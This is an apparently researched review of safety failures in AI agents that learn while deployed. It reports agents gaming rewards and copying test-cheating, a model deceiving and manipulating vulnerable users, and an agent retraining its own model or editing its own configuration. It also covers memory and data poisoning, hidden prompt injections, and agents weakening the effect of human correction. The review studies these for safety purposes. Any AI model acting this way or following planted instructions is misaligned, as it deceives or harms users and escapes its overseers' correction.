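To test tools that agents write for themselves, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task might be to unpack an archive into a folder, which the agent could write a small program to do. In the second, the archive might contain a file path designed to reach outside the folder. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average. Sometimes the stored program had a security flaw, and sometimes the program was sound but the agent skipped a necessary check.

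The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the resulting 371 samples into tools. The best of six models refused 7.3% of them. Liu and colleagues found similar results with newer models, which accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects and acted unsafely in 24% to 56% of the paired tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did only slightly better than average, accepting 86% of the projects and acting unsafely in 40% of the tasks.

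Whether learning is to blame for these failures is less clear. Liu and colleagues report that all the rates were zero before the agents began to evolve. For the paired tasks, the rate had to be zero by definition, because an agent can fail only by reusing a stored tool, and the agents had none stored yet. An agent that wrote a new program for every job could make the same security mistakes each time. Learning makes a mistake persist, since one flawed program, once stored, can cause trouble in every later job that uses it.

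Workflow changes weakened refusals in a different way. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, which searches for better ways to organize an agent's steps, to optimize a coding agent for 20 rounds. The agent's refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and its attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers to each request and then combined them or chose among them. The final step tended to favour the most detailed answer, so it usually passed over refusals, which are short.

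If the model refuses 36.3% of the time, and the workflow returns a refusal only when all three attempts are refusals, a rough estimate of the expected refusal rate is 0.363³, or about 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because three attempts at the same request aren't really independent. But the model need not have become any more willing to help. The workflow was discarding refusals because they scored badly as answers to coding problems.

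### How many failures learning adds

An agent can behave differently on two runs of the same task, so comparing it before and after learning doesn't show that a particular lesson caused a particular failure. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running each learning agent alongside an identical one that couldn't update itself. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to 89 files, including email, calendars, finances and health records. They ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The models' weights stayed fixed, but depending on the test, an agent could rewrite its standing instructions, its way of handling memory, or its tools and skills.

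Each sequence began with ordinary tasks that encouraged a useful habit, then continued with tasks where that habit could do harm. For example, an assistant may need to combine a calendar entry, an email and an insurance record to prepare for a medical appointment. If it learns to always combine such records, it may later send an employer details the employer should not see. An agent could finish every later task without breaking a safety rule.

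The agents that had learned failed 316 of 720 safety tests, or 44%. Their frozen counterparts failed none.

The zero is largely a result of how the researchers chose the tests. For each sequence, they started with 12 safety tests and kept five that the frozen agent passed. A program then reworded each test up to five times, looking for a version that the learning agent failed and the frozen agent passed. This is a reasonable way to find failures that learning causes, but the 44% mainly measures how well the search worked. It doesn't mean that nearly half of users' requests would go wrong.

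Das and colleagues also counted failures across all the versions the search produced, including those it didn't keep. Learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32%, and frozen agents failed 833 of 3,435, or 24%. By this count, learning raised the number of failures by about a third.

Of the 3,435 attempts, both agents failed 591, only the learning agent failed another 514, and only the frozen agent failed 242. Some of the differences in each direction must be chance, but a learning agent does sometimes get right what its frozen copy gets wrong. The imbalance is too large to be luck alone. However, many attempts were rewordings of the same task, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The prompts also came from a search for ones that make learning agents fail, so an unselected sample of everyday requests might show a smaller gap.

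The agents did become more useful, completing 47.2% of the final tasks compared with 35.7% for the frozen agents. Completion improved in eight of the nine combinations of model and updated part. The exception was Kimi K2.5, which got worse when it could change its tools because the new tools were of little use beyond the tasks it had made them for.

Failures were most common among agents that changed their tools and skills, at 56%, compared with 39% for standing instructions and 37% for memory. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller asked, when it should have hidden them by default. Changes to standing instructions often went wrong because the agent adopted a rule for "all future" tasks and gave it priority over an earlier safety rule. With memory, the agent often kept a fact but lost the context that limited where it applied. Among the models, Kimi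 K2.5 failed most often, at 61%, and GPT 5.6 Luna least often, at 30%. Kimi K2.5 also graded all the answers, which is a potential weakness, although it graded both agents in every pair.

Das and colleagues then examined the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 wrote out before acting. They had another model track each risk, such as a private detail or an unsupported claim, and record whether the agent dealt with it. Learning agents left 47% of these risks unresolved, compared with 28% for frozen agents. They also planned to use risky information in 53% of their reasoning records, compared with 28% for frozen agents.

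The researchers built a monitor in which a classifier flags suspicious reasoning and a second model checks the flagged cases. On records set aside for testing, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from tools. An agent can reason sensibly about a tool and then run it without noticing that the tool is faulty.

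The monitor also needs readable reasoning. Das and colleagues couldn't include Grok 4.3 in this analysis because its developer encrypts the model's reasoning. UK AISI's results also suggest that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it out.

### Agents that retrained the model they ran on

All of these agents were self-learning by design. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the security company Irregular, describes a system whose owners might well have considered it static. One copy of a downloadable model powered an application that translated plain English into a made-up query language. A second copy powered a coding agent assigned to maintain the application.

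The application got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle queries correctly. They did not mention training. The agent decided that the model was the problem, trained it further, and replaced the old version. The application and all future copies of the agent then ran on the new model.

In one further demonstration, a retrained model absorbed sensitive information and could later repeat it without access to the source. In another, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Each change affected every service that used the model, including those unrelated to the original repair.

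Irregular had given the agent access to the weights, the training software and the means of releasing a new model, and these conditions mattered a lot. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had the tools for it, and less likely when the application's own code offered an obvious fix. Capable models sometimes proposed it without any hint in the task or the files, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The experiment shows that this can happen during routine maintenance, but we can't infer from it how often it will.

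Static and self-learning systems are harder to compare because whether a system stays static depends partly on what its agents have permission to change. A company could choose a frozen model for safety and still end up with a learning one because it gave a maintenance agent broad access and a vague instruction.

### Where safeguards held or improved

The learning methods in most of these experiments were not designed to preserve safety. Absolute-Zero rewards solved coding problems, AFlow keeps whichever workflow scores best on its coding tasks, and the memory systems save whatever seems likely to help with the next task. None of them rewards refusals. The experiments are therefore good evidence that safeguards tend to weaken when a system learns only from success at its tasks, and that this can happen without an attacker. They are much weaker evidence about systems whose designers also try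 to protect the safeguards.

The simplest protection is a written reminder, but its results are uneven. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, well short of the original 99.4%. Unsafe shortcuts in the 40 case histories fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. Liu and colleagues found that a warning about untrusted code cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance of malicious projects from 86% to 3% but barely affected Kimi K2 or Seed-OSS-36B. In their sales cases, a reminder ended GPT-5.2's unsafe behaviour but made Kimi K2's slightly worse. Because the effect varies so much between models, developers can't rely on a reminder without testing it.

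Liu and colleagues also found a case in which learning made agents safer. They let agents built with OpenClaw, a program for running personal assistants, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then gave four models the file that one MiniMax-M2.1 agent had written for itself and tested each on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. The attack success rate fell from 53% to 33% for Qwen3-32B and from 23% to 13% for DeepSeek-V3.2. For each of the other two models, attacks succeeded on one fewer page.

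The agents seem to have become safer because of what they had been reading. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 34 discussed safety awareness, and Liu and colleagues suspect that human interference shaped much of the forum's content. The experiment covered only one rewritten file and one type of attack, so it doesn't show that agents generally become safer when they interact with each other. But it fits with what Zhao and colleagues found when their agents stored refusals, since in both cases the content of the experience determined whether behaviour became more or less safe. An agent becomes warier of scams after reading about them, and more willing to carry out the next task if it has only ever completed tasks.

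*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* describes the strongest counterexample, a way to protect refusals while a model trains itself by changing its weights. Before self-training begins, researchers find the small group of internal features that produces refusals, between 1.2% and 1.8% of the features their software identifies. During training, they add a penalty that grows as this group's behaviour moves away from the original. They measure that change with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

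With the penalty, all three models kept safety scores above 95% throughout and improved at their tasks as much as models trained without it. A more obvious method used a separate model to score each output for safety and penalize unsafe ones. This slowed the decline in safety but didn't stop it, and the models learned less.

This supports the forgetting explanation, because if holding a few features steady prevents most of the loss, the loss must come largely from changes to those features. It also shows that learning doesn't have to weaken refusals, at least in these models, which are small, with between one billion and four billion weights. However, the method protects refusals specifically, and many of the failures that Das and colleagues found were of another kind, in which an assistant carried out a reasonable request but shared too much information with the wrong person.

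## How feedback and hostile input can steer a learning system

Most of the agents in those experiments learned from whether a task had succeeded. Commercial systems also learn from people's reactions, such as when a user gives a thumbs-up, sends an irritated follow-up message or deletes a suggestion. Each user, including one who wants to corrupt the system, therefore has a little influence over how it responds to everyone else.

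### How the loop works

A system that learns from feedback answers a request, and the user reacts. Software converts the reaction into a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The changed system then answers the next requests. The score r for an answer has two parts:

r = u + e

The term u is how much good the answer did, and e is the error in the measurement. The training program uses only r, so it will increase e as readily as u, and faster if e is easier to increase. Careless scoring rules and users who like flattery create errors, and an attacker can create them on purpose. Errors can also build up, because each round of scores comes from people who have been using the latest version, and its answers may have changed what they do or approve of.

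Cursor, the company behind Cursor Tab, runs a loop like this for Composer, its coding model. The post *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the steps. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' responses into reward signals, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Because of the tests, this is closer to gated updating than to learning after every conversation.

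### Two shortcuts that Composer learned

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, so it never received a bad score for failing.

Some made-up numbers show why this paid. Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and a discarded example counts for nothing. If the chance of success is p, the expected score for trying is

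p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is negative whenever p is below one half. Breaking the call then scores better than trying on every task that Composer is more likely to fail than to complete. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

The other shortcut was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the scoring rule didn't penalize asking too many. The editing rate would have dropped steeply if the company hadn't noticed and changed the rule. The habit also affected the data for later updates, because users can't rate edits that Composer doesn't make.

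The root cause of both shortcuts was flawed scoring, not live learning, and the model could have learned the same tricks from the same rules in a simulator. Cursor has also reported that training on synthetic tasks led to unexpected reward hacking in a later version, Composer 2.5.

Jackson and colleagues think that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit any part of the product between the user's screen and the final score. But they also think it is more likely to be caught, since real users complain when they don't get what they need, whereas a simulator records a higher score. This is persuasive for failures that users can see. A programmer will notice an assistant that keeps asking questions, but may not notice one that writes insecure code. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must produce a better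 model. That is true, but in both of their examples the reward didn't fully capture what users wanted.

The loop did make Composer more useful. In a test with live users, edits from an updated Composer 1.5 stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

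OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also cited too much attention to short-term feedback.

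OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The results of the standard tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. In a small trial, users liked the new version, and OpenAI chose to trust the users over the testers, which it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI judges trials like this one partly by thumbs ratings and by which of two answers people prefer. Users who reward flattery in training will also reward it in the trial, so a trial that relies on their feedback can't catch this error in the training signal.

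The model flattered people because it had learned from user feedback, which a developer can use with or without pausing to inspect the result. Continuous learning wasn't the cause here either, since this was a gated update and the model's weights didn't change while it was flattering people. The inspection missed the problem, but OpenAI still had the old version and could undo the damage fairly easily by restoring it.

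### Learning which users to manipulate

OpenAI noticed the problem quickly because the new model flattered users generally. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that feedback can also produce a problem most users never see. The researchers repeatedly trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users.

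In one set of conversations, users wanted to book a trip but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. They gave low ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of going. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage violence, theft or drug use in users who rated encouragement highly.

The model learned to do this even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and it treated the others normally. It may seem that the other 98% should outvote them. Suppose a share g of users gives +1 to an answer that encourages a harmful habit, and everyone else gives it −1. If the model encourages everyone, its average score is

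g − (1 − g) = 2g − 1

or −0.96 when g is 2%. But conversations contain clues about who is vulnerable. A model that can pick up those clues can encourage only the 2%, score +1 with them, and lose nothing with anyone else. The majority's good judgement protects only the majority.

This kind of harm is hard to detect. Even if the model manipulated every vulnerable user, the rate across all users would be only 2%. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety training improved the models' results on safety tests but barely reduced the manipulation. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

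Another experiment shows how a system's outputs can change the data it learns from. The simulated users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers, so more users tried the harmful thing and the model's ratings rose.

Williams and colleagues concede that this last setup is unrealistic. All their users were simulated, and the model was small even for 2024, so the experiments show what user feedback can teach a model, but not how often it does so in products. They trained the model in separate rounds, so a developer using gated updates could run into the same problem.

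### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young adults in the United States, on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and expected it to improve by talking to people. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) attributes this to a coordinated attack by users who exploited a vulnerability. The company had built filters and stress-tested Tay beforehand, but had overlooked this attack.

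Microsoft's chatbot Tay is often cited as a system that learned from the wrong people, but it is weak evidence about the dangers of learning because Microsoft's apology for its offensive tweets doesn't explain what the vulnerability was or how Tay learned. Microsoft's first statement, quoted in Ingram (2016), suggests that learning was the cause: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." However, a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database found that many of the worst tweets were copied from users who told Tay to "repeat after me". A frozen program with the same feature would also have repeated them. Other offensive replies came without that instruction, so learning may have played some part.

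### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker plants inputs so that a system learns something harmful from them. In controlled experiments, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025, *LLM Hypnosis*) studied an attacker who could only type prompts and rate the answers. A few hundred such interactions were enough to change what a model told other people after its next round of training. The researchers made models describe an imaginary animal as real, repeat false financial news and write insecure code.

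They also tested what an attacker could do by editing the training data directly. With 10% of 2,000 examples poisoned, the model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack. These figures are an upper limit for what an ordinary user could achieve.

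The models were small, with about seven billion weights, and a popular chatbot receives so many ratings that one attacker's share would be tiny, but it is doubtful that this protects it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, using training sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant, so the share needed in the largest set was about a fortieth of the share needed in the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned later training of an existing model. They planted text rather than ratings, so the result applies to Hillel and colleagues' attack only by analogy, but it weakens the argument that honest data will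 outweigh an attacker's.

Both attacks can also work on systems that don't learn continuously. A backdoor planted in the original training data remains after the developer freezes the model, and ratings can corrupt a model updated twice a year. Between updates, though, the developer has time to search the collected ratings for suspicious patterns. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, asks in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* how anyone could keep malicious lessons out of a model that changes every day in response to millions of sessions. He isn't aware of much research on keeping a model well behaved under constant weight updates.

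### Poisoned memory

Attackers can also target an agent's memory, which doesn't require training the model. Suppose an agent reads an email that falsely says the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the instruction as a preference might leak every later invoice too, long after the email is no longer in its input.

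In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested how long such an instruction lasts. They gave agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The attacker added malicious text to one tool result in the first task and did nothing after that. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later task, first with simple text and then with text that another model had refined for the particular memory system.

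| Memory system | Simple text | Refined text |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% |

None of the five systems was safe, but their designs made a large difference. Graphiti stored the simple text in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, because it returns short facts about how things are related and often leaves out the rest of the record. A-MEM retrieved the text in 90% of later tasks.

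The instruction also spread within memory. When an agent acted on the planted text, it could write a new note about what it had done, which then became another source of the same instruction. Here the agent's own actions supplied the data for the feedback loop. With A-MEM, these later notes were involved in 40% of the tasks where poisoned text came back from memory, and in 63% with the refined text. Yang and colleagues suggest that several notes in agreement may make a malicious instruction look like established practice.

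The attack was weaker when memory already held a lot of harmless material. After about 48 earlier conversations, the agents carried out the attacker's goal in no more than 5.3% of later tasks, and with Letta they never did. A test on an agent with empty memory may therefore overstate the danger to one that has been working for months. With Memora, however, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

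*MemPoison* (2026) found higher rates, with poisoned memories shifting the responses of ten undefended agents towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Memories from other agents or from tools did more damage than those from users, so checking only what users type isn't enough.

Companies have already tried to influence what people's AI assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that carry hidden instructions for a visitor's assistant, such as to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, though this count doesn't show how many assistants followed the instructions. The aim was advertising, but the same method could plant more harmful instructions.

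Learning is a large part of the cause of these memory attacks. A frozen assistant with no memory can still follow instructions on a malicious web page, but it can't carry them into later sessions.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can learn from each other as well as from users. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed them not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents that cheated wrote code to produce the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

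Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a file showing its teammates' submissions from the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then varied the record to find out why agents copied the cheating. They did so partly because they treated acceptance as permission. A single sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, even though they had no example to copy. When the record added that an audit had reversed an acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But the record also showed agents a method that worked, so rejecting bad work isn't enough if other agents can still read it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents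 that then saw the cheats in the record cheated anyway.

Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%. In smaller teams, the timing of the warning mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

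The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the exact rates may not apply to other models.

All the agents had fixed weights, so a buyer would reasonably call each of them static. But the shared record lasted from one round to the next and changed what the agents did, so the team as a whole was learning. Testing the agents one at a time would have revealed only the 7% figure, not the 94% figure.

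A learning agent can also pass its habits to static ones. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning (training on rewards) to bring out cheating in agents based on downloadable models. Other agents then picked it up, including some that ran on stronger commercial models. The cheating also distorted how the teams worked, because the system could end up sending more tasks to the agents that cheated.

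Subramani and colleagues expect the spread to become more direct if future agents share a memory store or weight updates, since sharing work in conversation is inefficient. Lessons stored as text are readable but also easy to copy, so an agent could pass on everything it has learned by copying a few files. It couldn't do this with weights it can't access.

### What continuous learning adds

These failures can all happen in some form without continuous learning, but continuous learning can make them harder to contain, partly because it can produce new versions so quickly. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the GPT-4o release to act on the problem. In that time, a five-hour cycle like Cursor's produces 14 new versions, each trained on people's reactions to the one before. By the time anyone identified a fault, it could have shaped most of the recent training data. A fast cycle also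 delivers repairs sooner once somebody has found the fault.

People also have less opportunity to choose what the system learns when it learns during use, because its incentives then come from the job. Subramani and colleagues compare this to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about how they spend their time. Commercial pressure could make this worse. Patel expects companies whose models learn mainly from use to release them sooner, because every month of private testing would be a month of lost experience.

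How long a bad lesson lasts depends on how the system stores it. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% of the time for those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the habit disappeared. The memory attacks lasted longer, probably because a planted instruction is easier to write down than a general willingness to cheat. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat would do lasting damage if it entered a training set. If it did, restoring an earlier version would remove the damage but also everything useful the system had learned since.

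## Whether a learning system's goals can change

The failures described so far are changes in behaviour, such as an agent refusing less often, cheating on a test or following a planted instruction. Arguments that link learning to catastrophe are about goals, meaning the outcomes a system's actions keep steering towards, even in situations it never met in training. People can usually correct a bad habit once they notice it, but a capable system with a bad goal could find new ways to reach that goal and could treat correction as an obstacle.

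The argument has four premises: that the rewards a system receives while in use shape its goals, that an agent can reason its way to new values, that a system able to change how it learns may stop responding to correction, and that all of this can happen faster than people can judge it. The first two describe how a goal could go wrong, and the last two describe why people might fail to correct it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these premises than for others.

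### What rewards in use select for

A system that learns while in use takes its incentives from the job it is doing, and some jobs reward bad traits. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that people in sales or negotiation often become more manipulative over time, and an agent doing the same work might too. The post cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing, so doing the job well meant learning to conceal AI involvement.

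Feedback can also reward behavior that nobody intended. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, give the example of a system whose actions happen to get it more computing power. Its results improve, so the feedback reinforces acquiring resources. They add that a system has more time to drift from its design if it runs for long without a reset.

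Experiments partly support the premise that a learning system's goals can change. From user feedback, Cursor's Composer learned to avoid risky edits, and a small chat model learned to manipulate vulnerable users. It is harder to show that a model has acquired a new goal and not just a set of habits, because researchers need a situation in which the two would lead to different actions.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Its behaviour suggests that training had taught it to value keys, although it was rewarded only for opening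 chests.

This is good evidence that a system can learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded, but the AI learned that goal before release. To show that a system's goals change through use, researchers would have to run a test like this on the same agent before and after months of work. The closest result so far suggests a weaker effect than a change in goals, since most of the cheating habit in Vaid's experiments disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

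### Reasoning about conflicting values

An agent can also acquire new goals through its own reasoning. The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for a process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. His main example is utilitarians, who start from roughly the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare.

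Suppose a developer trains an agent to be helpful, harmless and honest. These values will eventually conflict, and the agent might resolve the conflict by ranking one above the other two. An agent with memory can save that ranking and start its next task with it.

Subramani and colleagues expect other triggers as well. An agent may have to work out what people would want when their preferences are unclear. It may change its mind about a fact that its values depend on, as when someone who cares about conscious beings concludes that consciousness doesn't exist. Developers may also ask for reflection. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes the model will examine its values and find that it endorses them.

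If a learning system's goals change, the result could be an improvement, such as concern for animals, or something monstrous, such as a decision to end all suffering by killing everyone who might suffer.

Subramani and colleagues argue that a capable agent will be able to question its goals, because planning often involves dropping a subgoal. This is their reply to the objection that an agent can think about how to do a job without asking whether the job is worth doing. They concede that it is less obvious that the agent would question its most basic values, and that several other researchers disagree with them about what triggers systematization. Their evidence is mostly an analogy with philosophers, so this premise is still a conjecture.

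There is better evidence that changes in memory can last unnoticed. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) relays a report about an agent, built with the personal-assistant software OpenClaw, that set up a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent had an instruction to ask before acting, but its software discarded that instruction while compressing a full working memory. The agent began deleting its user's email, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

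Neither agent seems to have reconsidered its values. The second case is in some ways more worrying, because the agent kept its task but lost the limit on it, and this didn't require any reflection.

### Teachability

More feedback can correct a system's goals only while the system still responds to feedback. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) call this property teachability in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. A self-modifying agent is teachable if it can still take in new information from people, including corrections, new limits and different goals, after any sequence of permitted changes to itself. Permitted changes are those that the agent's own approval process, or an outside control, allows. The new information must affect both the agent's internal picture of the world and its decisions. The definition covers only a stated range of deployment conditions.

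Wang and colleagues describe the learner as five parts:

ℓ = (H, A, M, S, R)

In a learning agent, H is the set of ideas the agent can represent, A is its update rule, M determines which changes to itself it accepts, S is its memory and R is its reward. Safety researchers mostly study R and S. But an agent could become harder to correct through any of the other three. It could lose the concept that a correction refers to (H), weaken the effect of corrections (A), or reject changes that would make it easier to correct (M).

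Their simplest example is a learner with two sources of feedback, which can be written as

change in the system = α × (task reward) + β × (human correction)

Suppose the agent can edit β and halves it ten times. The same correction then moves the agent about a thousandth as far. The agent still does its job and runs its updates, and it may pass every test of its current behaviour. Wang and colleagues call this structural incorrigibility, because the agent has become impossible to correct even though it never intended to resist. They suggest agents may be under pressure to make such edits, since corrections can lower the score an agent is trying to raise.

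Wang and colleagues' experiment, which they call a toy example, is small and uses artificial data. They trained one model up to a fixed limit and another to more than twice that limit, then gave both the same correction. Accuracy before the correction was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The correction raised accuracy on new examples by 0.50 percentage points for the first model and 0.44 for the second, but the error ranges around those gains, about 0.39 and 0.33, overlap almost completely. Neither model edited its own learning rule, so the experiment shows at most that longer training can make a model slightly harder to correct.

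Stronger support comes from research on ordinary continual learning, which has found that deep networks can gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. This is called loss of plasticity. It can happen to a network that has no control over its own training, so a system can become unteachable without modifying itself. But loss of plasticity affects all learning, whereas the safety worry is about an agent that keeps learning its job while ignoring corrections.

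### When self-improvement makes learning unreliable

The idea of teachability builds on a theorem in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025). The theorem is about the "utility-learning tension", in which a change can raise an agent's score now but damage its ability to learn later.

A learner picks one rule from a family of possible rules. The usual measure of the family's size is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, rules that divide points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial of degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1. A family that can produce any labels for the available data will fit random noise as easily as a real pattern, so a good fit is no evidence that the chosen rule will work on new data.

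Now let the agent increase d whenever this improves its score. Each step looks reasonable, but with no upper limit on d, the agent can eventually fit anything. Wang and colleagues consider the set G of all the rules that an agent could reach through its own changes. They prove that reliable learning is possible if and only if there is some finite K for which

VC(G) ≤ K

"Reliable" here means that, given enough examples, the learner must get close to the best rule in G with high probability, wherever the examples come from. With m examples, its error exceeds that rule's error by at most √(K/m), ignoring constants and smaller terms. If m is 10,000 and K is 100, this bound is 0.1. If K grows to 10,000, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because the error can't exceed 1.

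They also propose two gates for self-modification. The first is a cap on K, fixed in advance. The second requires each change to reduce error on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the most a validation result can be off for any rule under the cap. The old and new results could each be off by ε, so subtracting 2ε leaves a true improvement of at least τ. Requiring a minimum improvement also limits the number of changes. If an agent starts with 30% error and can reach 10% at best, it can make at most 20 changes when each must gain one percentage point.

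The gates help only if the agent can't rewrite them. Either someone outside the agent has to protect them, or every change to them has to pass the same test. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem.

The theorem is proved under assumptions that leave out much of what makes learning during use worrying. All the examples must come independently from one unchanging source, so the agent's actions can't affect its data and the world can't change. The loss must be bounded, and the training and validation data must be independent of each other. The analysis covers one kind of self-modification at a time and ignores computing time. The agent also changes itself only after proving that the change will raise its immediate utility, which no language-model agent does.

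A system can keep learning after release without losing the theorem's guarantee. A model with a fixed number of weights, each stored to limited precision, can represent only finitely many rules, so K is finite however long it trains. Switching training methods within the same family also stays within the boundary, and Wang and colleagues class it as ordinary continual learning. Deep networks often do well on new data even when bounds of this kind guarantee nothing, so a system that loses the guarantee may still learn well in practice.

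The 2026 paper applies the result to safety by treating human corrections as the m examples. If the agent's capacity grows far beyond the number of corrections, it could satisfy each one as a special case and leave its general behaviour unchanged. The analogy is plausible, but the theorem is about predicting data, not goals.

### Loops that outrun human judgement

The fourth premise comes from control theory. An open-loop system carries out a plan without responding to the results, while a closed-loop system uses the results to adjust. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an online post, argues that open-loop AI is less likely to threaten human survival because somebody else has to improve it and can stop to think. The post proposes limits on AI that changes its own behaviour without human involvement in training, and guesses that a moratorium might make people 20% safer.

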